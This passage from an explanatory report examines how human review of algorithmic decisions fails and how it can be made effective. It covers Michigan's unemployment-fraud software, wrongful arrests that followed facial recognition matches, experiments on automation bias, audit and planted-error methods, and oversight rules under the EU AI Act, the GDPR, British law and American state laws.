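The software was the weakest step in this case because so many of its findings were false. Without staff review, the bad screening tool led to tens of thousands of penalties. Sending every case to staff would have helped, but even if they caught 86% of the false findings, a generous estimate, almost half of the findings left would still be wrong. The office would also have had to fix or discard the rule.

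In 2017, the state settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, and agreed to review the fraud findings and repay people it had wrongly penalized. Another group of claimants sought damages in state court, and the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could sue the state for money when it violated their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

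### Arrests after facial recognition matches

Police who have a picture of an unknown suspect can use face recognition software to search for similar faces among driver's licence photos, mugshots or images from the internet. The software usually returns a ranked list of candidates. An examiner or detective picks one, and the police should then look for other evidence that this person committed the crime.

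In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by facial recognition software without independent evidence linking them to the crime. It counted eight known wrongful arrests. In most of them, basic police work such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos would have cleared the person before the arrest.

| Step | What it was meant to check | What happened in the wrongful arrests | Still unknown |
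|---|---|---|---|
| Software search | Whose stored photo resembles the suspect | It returned an innocent person who looked similar | How often searches return only innocent people |
| Choice of a candidate | Whether the resemblance is convincing | An examiner or detective selected that person | How many wrong candidates examiners reject |
| Investigation | Whether other evidence fits | Police often failed to check an alibi or a physical difference | How often such checks clear someone |
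| Photo line-up | Whether a witness recognizes the suspect | In several cases, a witness picked the software's match | How often witnesses reject a wrong match |
| Warrant or charge | Whether there is enough evidence | A judge or prosecutor relied on the police account | How much they knew about the software's role |

The line-up depends on the software's match in a way that an ordinary line-up does not, although it looks like the strongest check because a human witness confirms the machine's candidate. The software finds the candidate by searching a huge collection for the face most similar to the culprit's. Detectives then place his photo among those of other people, often five, who fit a general description. If he is innocent, he is still likely to resemble the culprit more than the others do, so an honest witness with an imperfect memory may well pick him.

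An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose half of suspects are guilty, whether police found them by ordinary means or with software. Witnesses pick the culprit from a line-up 70% of the time when he is in it. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found him by ordinary means, but 50% of the time if software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit. In 100 line-ups of ordinary suspects, witnesses would pick 35 guilty and five innocent people, so a pick would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 88%. In 100 line-ups of software matches, they would pick 35 guilty and 25 innocent people, so a pick would raise it only to 58%.

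In 2018, someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and a facial recognition search using an image from the security video led to an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams. A security contractor then picked him from a photo line-up, but she had not seen the theft, only the same video. The line-up therefore repeated the software's comparison of the same two faces, and it could not reveal that they belonged to different people who looked alike. Police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that directly follows one.

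Detectives can weaken the line-up further by how they run it. Christopher Gatlin spent more than a year in jail in Missouri over an attack on a security guard. The guard had suffered a brain injury and remembered little of the attack. According to the Post, video of the session shows detectives prompting the guard toward Gatlin's photo.

Later cases follow the same course. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a facial recognition match and a line-up in which the victim picked him. Williams, who is not related to the Detroit case, was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case. The description and the phone data were the independent checks, and police had the description on file before the arrest.

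In a North Dakota bank-fraud case that became public in March 2026, police relied on a match to a Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps. According to local news reports, a detective compared her licence and social-media photos with the bank's video and judged that she was the same person. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee. The detective had only rechecked the resemblance, which was real, while the bank records were evidence of where she was.

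The software in these cases found similar faces, as it was built to do. Better software would return fewer wrong people, but it could also make detectives more confident in the matches that remain. The weakest step was the investigation after the match, which police often skipped even though it was the only step that could separate a culprit from a lookalike.

### What the cases share and what they cannot show

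In all three cases, the process had more checks on paper than in practice. Some did not happen, such as the civilian-harm review in Minab and the staff decision in most Michigan cases. Others used the same evidence as the step before them, as a witness does when rewatching the security video. In each case, somebody could easily have exposed the mistake with evidence from another source: a recent satellite image, a date from an employer or a suspect's whereabouts.

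The errors began in different places, however. In Minab a database was out of date, in Michigan a formula produced false accusations from true records, and in the arrests people treated a resemblance as an identification. A better reviewer in the Iran war would have had to find one school among more than 1,000 first-day targets, while one in Michigan would have had to reject most of the accusations that MiDAS made. The pressure on reviewers also differed, because commanders in the Iran war were in a hurry and Michigan had designed its process to run without any reviewers.

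All three cases are famous because they ended badly, which limits what they can show about human review in general. Anyone who traces a disaster backwards will find a failed check, because a successful one would have prevented it. Suppose a review process receives 100 wrong targets and catches 99. An inquiry into the one it missed would find an overlooked warning, a hurried reviewer and an old record, which would make the process look hopeless. If the process caught only ten, inquiries into the other 90 would report the same kinds of failure.

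To judge the process, we would need to know how many errors it caught and how often the same shortcuts caused no harm. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nobody has published how many of those targets had outdated records, how many were struck after a commander waived a warning, or how many were misidentified. Police departments also seldom publish how many searches they run or how many matches investigators rule out.

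Comparisons with the time before AI have the same gap. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and with the Kabul strike of 2021. These cases show that armed forces have made such mistakes for years, but not whether software has made them more or less common. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm, found that none had examined the technology used to select the target.

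The known cases are also the ones somebody managed to prove. Trevis Williams's phone had recorded his location, and the school in Minab had been visible in satellite images for years. An innocent person without an alibi may accept a plea bargain, and a claimant who cannot afford a lawyer may pay the penalty. Their cases then enter the statistics as correct decisions. The eight arrests in the Post's count are therefore a minimum and may overrepresent errors that were easy to prove.

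Michigan comes closest to avoiding these problems because the agency reviewed tens of thousands of its fraud findings, not only those that had become scandals. It did not review the people it had cleared, however, so the review shows how often accusations were false but not how much fraud the system missed.

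## How to make checks work and where to spend them

A remedy for poor reviewing is worth adopting if it raises the catch rate enough to justify the extra false alarms and time. Many trials report only overall accuracy, which hides this trade-off. Results from one workplace also may not apply to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

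### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a caseworker assesses a claim before she sees the model's flag, the flag cannot influence her first judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this order and two other ways to interrupt automatic acceptance, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

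Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made participants answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The middle row is an estimate from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
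| AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Participants followed 64% of wrong suggestions without forcing and 48% with it. About a quarter of the time, participants in both groups rejected the wrong ingredient but chose another wrong one. In a benefits office, such a rejection would still be useful because it would stop the letter.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Forcing also seemed to make people reject more good suggestions, although chance or rounding could explain a five-point difference. If the estimates are right, forcing lowers overall accuracy when the AI is wrong less than about a fifth of the time. An office might still want to use forcing if a wrong flag does much more harm than a missed overpayment.

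The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement, rose from 2% to 11% among those people and from 3% to 6% among the rest.

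Later results are less encouraging. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, physicians who had answered first caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, chance could explain that gap taken alone, but the result does not support answering first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

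Physicians who answered first could still change their answers after seeing the AI's. An office could instead send a colleague every case in which the caseworker's first answer differs from the model's. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and a caseworker working alone would reject 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The colleague would receive 40 wrong flags and 95 right ones. The office could then still catch most of the errors the caseworker finds alone, but she would have to assess every claim without the model's help, and the colleague would have 135 extra files to review.

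### Explanations, warnings and confidence signals

An explanation may not help people notice when the software is wrong, though many designers hope it will. In the carbohydrate experiment, the participants who found the right ingredient only 8% of the time were given explanations. Romeo and Conti also warned in their 2025 review of automation bias that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple.

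Explanations can help if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* summarizes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A flag with the explanation "earnings pattern inconsistent with claim" gives a caseworker nothing to verify. If the flag instead shows that March wages are exactly double February's, with both payslips attached, she can check it in seconds and knows what to ask the employer.

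Warnings take even less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified 60 tissue images with an AI that gave the same kind of wrong advice on ten of them, then classified more images without it. A warning reduced how much participants adopted the AI's bias. But warnings alone are unlikely to achieve much, since Lyell's medical students also received one and still missed most of the errors that faulty software failed to flag.

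A confidence signal is more specific, because it points to the cases that need attention. In a follow-up to their trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the trial's purpose was to set expectations, so physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

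The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. The overall score does not show whether physicians also rejected more good advice, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Language models may also detect planted errors more easily than errors they tend to make themselves, and the light would be green for a mistake that all the models share.

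Suppose such a signal in the benefits office marks 70% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 flags are wrong, it marks 35 wrong flags and 95 right ones. A marked flag is then wrong 27% of the time and an unmarked one 1.7% of the time, so an extra minute spent on a marked flag is far more likely to catch an error. But if the caseworker treats unmarked flags as safe, she will miss the other 15 errors.

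### Planted errors and regular practice

Airport screeners search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into pictures of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was fake.

A benefits office could put files with known errors into each caseworker's queue. If 1% of 1,000 real flags are wrong, adding 40 planted errors raises the share of wrong files to 4.8%. Caseworkers may then miss fewer of the errors they overlook because errors are rare.

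Planted errors also measure the catch rate, because the office knows the right answers, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. A caseworker who catches 32 of 40 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 64% to 91%. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. At five minutes a file, 200 tests take nearly 17 hours, so the office would have to spread them over several months.

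The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all doubled wages, staff will learn to look for doubled wages, and the measured catch rate will overstate how often they catch other errors. The office should also include files it knows to be correct, because staff who expect a test may object to more correct files. It has to remove every planted file before a letter goes out.

Tests cannot replace a skill that staff have lost, so some industries require practice. Gan and Gan cite American rules that require nuclear reactor operators to do the job for at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Caseworkers could similarly assess a few claims each week without the model.

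In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization with the best automated checker would spend about 15% more to keep its staff skilled enough to catch half of all errors whenever the checker failed. Organizations with weaker checkers would spend nothing extra, because their staff already kept that much skill. As an emergency measure when the best checker fails, staff could accept more false alarms. In the simulation, accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% initially raised the share of errors they caught from 21.5% to 50.6%.

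### Caps on cases per reviewer

A cap on daily caseload prevents managers from assigning more files than a reviewer has time to read. The evidence for caps is indirect, because the studies of patent examiners and of pathologists (the latter by Rosbach and colleagues) looked at time per case, not caps.

The formula from the earlier section on hurried review can help set a daily cap on files. If five minutes on a file gives a catch rate of 80%, as assumed there, a caseworker who reviews for seven hours a day could handle 84 files at that rate, 58 at 90%, or 45 at 95%. A cap helps only if she uses the time available for each file, which it does not ensure.

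Files above the cap also need a reviewer. Suppose 500 files arrive each day and the office has one caseworker. If she reviews 84 properly and the other 416 go through unreviewed, she catches about 13% of all errors. If she spreads her seven hours over all 500 files, at 50 seconds each, the formula predicts that she catches 24%. In this case the cap means she catches fewer errors, unless she needs most of those 50 seconds just to open the file.

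Adding reviewers may move the shortage elsewhere. Gan and Gan cite ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The conference more than doubled its list of reviewers. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 32%, so the load per chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

### Dividing time between steps

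An office with a fixed amount of review time has to decide which steps to spend it on. Suppose errors enter the records in 4% of cases and the letters in 1%, and a separate check looks for each kind. The office can afford six minutes of checking per case. If the catch rate at each step is 1 − exp(−*k* × *t*), the office should choose *t*₁ and *t*₂ to minimize

residual error rate ≈ *e*₁ × exp(−*k* × *t*₁) + *e*₂ × exp(−*k* × *t*₂), where *t*₁ + *t*₂ = 6

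Here *k* is the rate at which checking finds errors (written *a* earlier), and in this example it is 0.5 per minute at both steps.

Each minute should go where it removes the most errors. The first minutes go to the records, which contain four times as many errors as the letters. After ln(4) ÷ 0.5, or about 2.8 minutes, the error rate in the records has fallen from 4% to 1%, the same as in the letters. From then on, a minute removes the same number of errors at either step, so the office divides the remaining 3.2 minutes equally. In total, the records get about 4.4 minutes and the letters 1.6.

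| Minutes on records and letters | Record errors left | Letter errors left | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0.20% | 1.00% | 1.20% |
| 3 and 3 | 0.89% | 0.22% | 1.12% |
| 4.4 and 1.6 | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.89% |
| 1.6 and 4.4 | 1.79% | 0.11% | 1.90% |

Spending all the time on the weakest step gives a worse result than splitting it equally. But if the office had less than 2.8 minutes per case, it should spend all of that time on the records.

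In the last row, the office uses the right method but mixes up the two entry rates. Its residual error rate is more than twice the best one and well above what an equal split gives. An office that has not measured its entry rates is therefore safer dividing its time equally than acting on a confident guess.

How quickly checking finds errors matters too. If record errors are hard to find, so that *k* is only 0.05 for the records, the first 1.8 minutes should go to the letters, because a minute there removes more errors even though more errors enter at the records. For mistakes that the file doesn't show, such as doubled wages, a direct feed of employers' payslips may help more than extra checking time.

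The best division of checking time also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. To minimize expected harm instead of the number of errors, the office multiplies each entry rate by the average loss from an error of that kind. If *k* is again 0.5 for both steps and a wrong letter does ten times as much damage as a wrong record, the letters should get 3.9 minutes and the records 2.1.

### Measuring escaped errors with random audits

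To find the entry and catch rates, an office has to look for errors that nobody has noticed. It can draw a random sample of approved cases and investigate each one thoroughly, for example by phoning the employer. The auditor should not know what the first reviewer decided. Mixing in some rejected cases helps hide the decision and also shows how many rejections were false alarms.

In the first benefits office example, the caseworker objected to 59 of 1,000 flags and was right about 40 of them. If an audit of 200 of the 941 approved flags finds two wrong ones, the error rate in the sample is 1%, which suggests that the caseworker missed about nine errors in total. The estimated catch rate is then 40 out of about 49, or about 81%.

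An estimate based on two errors is very uncertain. The true share of wrong approvals could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 3.6%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 54% to 97%. If a longer audit found 20 errors in 2,000 approvals, the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 73% to 87%. Even if an audit found no errors in 300 approvals, the true share of wrong approvals could be as high as 1%.

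The auditors should also record where each error entered, because the allocation rule needs a separate rate for each step. They should sample every route, including any fast route and any cases the software cleared by itself. If a route handles only 5% of cases, a simple random sample of 200 would include about ten from that route, so the office should audit more of its cases and adjust the totals to account for the extra ones.

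Audits find real errors, whereas planted errors may be unrealistic. But an audit misses any error that the auditor's evidence does not reveal, and planted errors show more quickly whether a particular reviewer is getting worse. An office with enough cases could reasonably use both.

### When the software does better alone

The measurements may show that human review makes decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations.

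On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

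Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A human reviewer can improve on the AI only in cases that she would get right and the AI would get wrong, and she can do damage in cases that only the AI would get right. If the errors were independent, people and the AI would have disagreed on about 48% of the hotel reviews, and the AI would have been right in 69% of those disagreements. People with AI settled about 60% of them correctly, so they would have done better by always siding with the AI. In the bird cases, they would have settled about 86% of disagreements correctly.

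*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a similar pattern from a mathematical model. In the model, people overestimate how independent the AI's advice is of their own information. When the two sources of information overlap little, a person with AI always does better than a person alone. The combination also does better than the AI alone while the AI is weak, but beyond some level of capability, the AI does best alone because the person misjudges the overlap.

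The experiments in the 2024 analysis ended in 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found similar results. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

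The two analyses differ on explanations, which made no significant difference in the first but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the second. Both point toward dividing up the work. In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, and their average gain could have been chance. Because the experiments also differed in other ways, these comparisons do not prove that dividing the work caused the gain. In the benefits office, the model could compare records while the caseworker phones employers, instead of both judging the same file.

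The negative averages justify testing human review, but not abolishing it everywhere. An office does not know beforehand whether its software or its staff will do better, and that can change when the software changes. Medical Economics reports on a JAMA essay arguing that AI alone outperforms doctors working with AI wherever it consistently outperforms doctors alone. Consistency matters because people in the heart-sound experiment could still correct some errors after the AI had become unreliable.

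An office can also narrow its review. For example, a caseworker could review only the 130 of 1,000 flags that the confidence signal marks, which include 35 of the 50 wrong ones. In this example, she catches 80% of the wrong flags she reviews and objects to 2% of the correct ones, and her objections are final.

| Flags reviewed | Wrong flags confirmed | Right flags rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
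| All 1,000 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| The 130 marked ones | 22 | 2 | 24 |

The narrower review takes 87% less time and leaves fewer wrong decisions, but it more than doubles the number of claimants who lose money they are owed. An office that cares most about those claimants should keep the full review or use some of the saved time to review a sample of unmarked flags.

Doctors have begun to test selective review. According to the title of a trial presented at the European Society of Cardiology's congress, ESC's *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), reviewing half of a language model's outputs was enough to preserve diagnostic accuracy. This result can hold only if the system is good at choosing which half to review.

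### One reader instead of two

The strongest evidence for narrowing human review comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), this reduced the reading workload by 44%. If every mammogram got one or two readings, about 88% must have had a single reader.

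The final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher. The 12% reduction that ecancer reports could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

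Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. These sensitivity figures may somewhat overstate the AI's advantage. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 compared with 262), but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more cancers in total. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers. Some of the extra 65 may be cancers that would have appeared more than two years later, or never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer years early would be a benefit, and the AI group did have fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48).

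The trial cannot show that the second reader was unnecessary, because the remaining reader also had help from the AI's marks. It also doesn't support removing people altogether, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all the sites were in Sweden and used the same AI system and the same type of mammography machine.

A larger British trial will test whether most breast screening images need only one specialist when AI assists. Nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. A human will still read every scan.

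### What a reviewer adds besides accuracy

Most of these experiments score people only on whether they reach the right answer. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal, accepts that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning. It adds that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI.

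A reviewer can gather facts as well as judge them. A caseworker may learn from a phone call that a claimant's employer has closed, or that the claimant did not understand the form. Experiments that use a fixed set of files do not measure this contribution.

Some disagreements with software are about what to do rather than what is true. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* considers three general rules for doctors who disagree with an AI: defer to it, overrule it or ask another doctor. It finds shortcomings in all three and argues that the right response depends on the kind of disagreement and the AI's role. A doctor and an AI might disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, or about whether a frail patient should have an operation. If the AI has a better accuracy record than the doctor, that is a reason to follow it on the scan, but it does not settle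 how much risk the patient should accept.

Reviewers can also explain a decision to the person it affects and take responsibility for it. To do either honestly, a caseworker has to know the file and have the power to change the outcome, and approving a whole page of flags at once gives her neither.

Skilled reviewers are worth keeping because they can do the work if the software fails, and because their objections can reveal faults in it, as they did at DWP. Neither reason requires them to approve every case. Regular practice can preserve their skill, and random audits can expose faults that routine approval would miss. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and software developers may be better placed than individual physicians to notice a failing system, because they can monitor its results across many patients.

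## What the law requires of human oversight

A law on human oversight can require that a person take part in a decision, or it can require that the person's review be effective. An office can prove that someone took part with a signature, but to prove that the review is effective, it has to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. Most current laws fall between the two, requiring a reviewer with certain powers, training and information but not evidence that the reviewer finds mistakes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment."

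### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act attaches heavy duties to "high-risk" systems. These include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so the model in the invented benefits office would count as high-risk if the office were in the EU.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The results for Lyell's forewarned medical students suggest that awareness is a weak remedy.

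Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organization that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure one. Article 15 does require the supplier to declare how accurate the software is, so an office will have an accuracy figure for its model but not for the caseworker who reviews the model's output.

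Article 14 also takes for granted that reviewers have enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* the time each one needs and *C* the reviewer time available. If the total load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which it exceeds their capacity by only 2.6 years. If growth slows to 15%, doubling them buys five years. Naito has not tested the model on real institutions, and it concerns places such as patent offices, where anyone can submit more work. A benefits office has more control over how many claims it flags. A court could read "necessary support" in Article 26 as including enough time, but the Act gives no figure.

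Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows one of them to be the person operating the system. The rule does not require either of them to consult any evidence besides the two faces. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 40% of lookalikes. If their mistakes were independent, 16% of lookalikes would get past both. A correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes would raise that to 28%.

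EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate. Article 26 separately bars police from relying solely on a match from recorded images to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. A line-up built around the match might satisfy Article 26 while adding little independent evidence.

No office has to meet these high-risk duties yet. Many of them were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses the Act lists, such as benefits, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

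### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes with safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid by having a person sign off at the end.

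The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

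The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision would have left a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain its method and the lender did not know it.

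The judgment therefore depends on whether the score or the human review determines the outcome, and a high refusal rate alone doesn't show which. Suppose two banks each refuse 96% of applicants with low scores. An auditor then gives their loan officers the same files with the scores hidden, a test the Court did not ask for. Officers at the first bank refuse 40% of the applicants, and those at the second refuse 93%. The score therefore changes the outcome for at least 56% of these applicants at the first bank, but possibly for as few as 3% at the second, where officers reach nearly the same refusal rate from other evidence.

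The same reasoning could apply to the benefits office if its caseworker confirmed almost every flag simply because the model had raised it. But the Court's argument relied partly on the involvement of three separate parties, whereas in the benefits office one organization runs both the model and the review. Even if the flag counted as a decision, it could still be legal, because a national law could authorize it with safeguards.

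Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023), in *Bias through Verifiability*, find the legal distinction between full and partial automation unconvincing because both carry comparable risks. They propose that human involvement should count as meaningful only if the reviewer can verify the output. That depends on the system, the user and the working conditions, and they argue that the weakest of the three limits how well the reviewer can do it. This is plausible in extreme cases, since extra time does not help a caseworker whose file contains no payslips. But they base the claim on studies in which changing any one factor affected automation bias, which would also happen if strength in one factor could make up for weakness in another.

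### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful.

The new law also permits more automation. An organization may make most significant decisions without human involvement if it informs the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data.

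The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Human review therefore meets the standard even if the reviewer never uses that opportunity.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, set out the general test for human review in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. She should do this for every person affected, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO opened the draft to consultation and plans a statutory code, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

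In the earlier example, a caseworker who reviewed only the 130 flags marked by a confidence signal left fewer wrong decisions than one who reviewed all 1,000. Under the ICO's reading, however, the other 870 decisions would be solely automated. The office could still review selectively, but it would have to provide the legal safeguards and, for any decision that used health data, meet one of the narrow exceptions.

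The ICO has found that employers often misjudge whether their decisions count as automated. In its *Meaningful human involvement*, a set of findings on recruitment software, most employers thought that their managers made the hiring decisions. The evidence suggested that managers concentrated on high scorers and often rejected low scorers with little or no review. In one case study, a manager reads the answers of "green" candidates and glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated even though a person clicked the button. A good candidate with a mistakenly low score therefore gets almost no review.

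The regulator, the ICO, took a similar view before the new Act. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), it warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is needed because a careful reviewer of highly accurate software will also agree with it nearly every time. But a reviewer can meet all of the ICO's criteria and still miss most errors, because the criteria cover how she works, not how many errors she finds.

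### Two American state laws

In the United States, the rules vary by state. Spatola names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building frameworks for government AI. Montana's law, in force since October 2025, requires a person in an appropriate position of responsibility to review certain decisions and recommendations that AI systems produce for state and local government.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also periodically review the performance and outcomes of their AI tools, but this duty does not extend to measuring the doctors' performance. Cigna's doctors were qualified too, so requiring qualified reviewers would not by itself have stopped them from denying claims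 in batches.

The rules differ in how they would treat a government caseworker who approves a whole page of flags without opening the files:

| Rule | Would her approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| British test for intelligence services | Yes, because she had an opportunity to object |
| Montana's review requirement | Perhaps, depending on what counts as a review |
| British general test | Probably not, so the office would need the safeguards for automated decisions |
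| GDPR after the SCHUFA judgment | Probably not, if the flags determine the outcome |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Unclear, because its duties concern the system's design and her competence, authority and support |

### Green's argument against oversight requirements

Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan's School of Information, argued that requirements like these can do harm. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies. The argument has five steps:

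1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong or unfair and to correct it.
2. Experiments show that people cannot do this reliably. They accept bad advice, and they also override good advice.
3. Asking for "meaningful" oversight, or giving reviewers more discretion or explanations, does not solve the problem.
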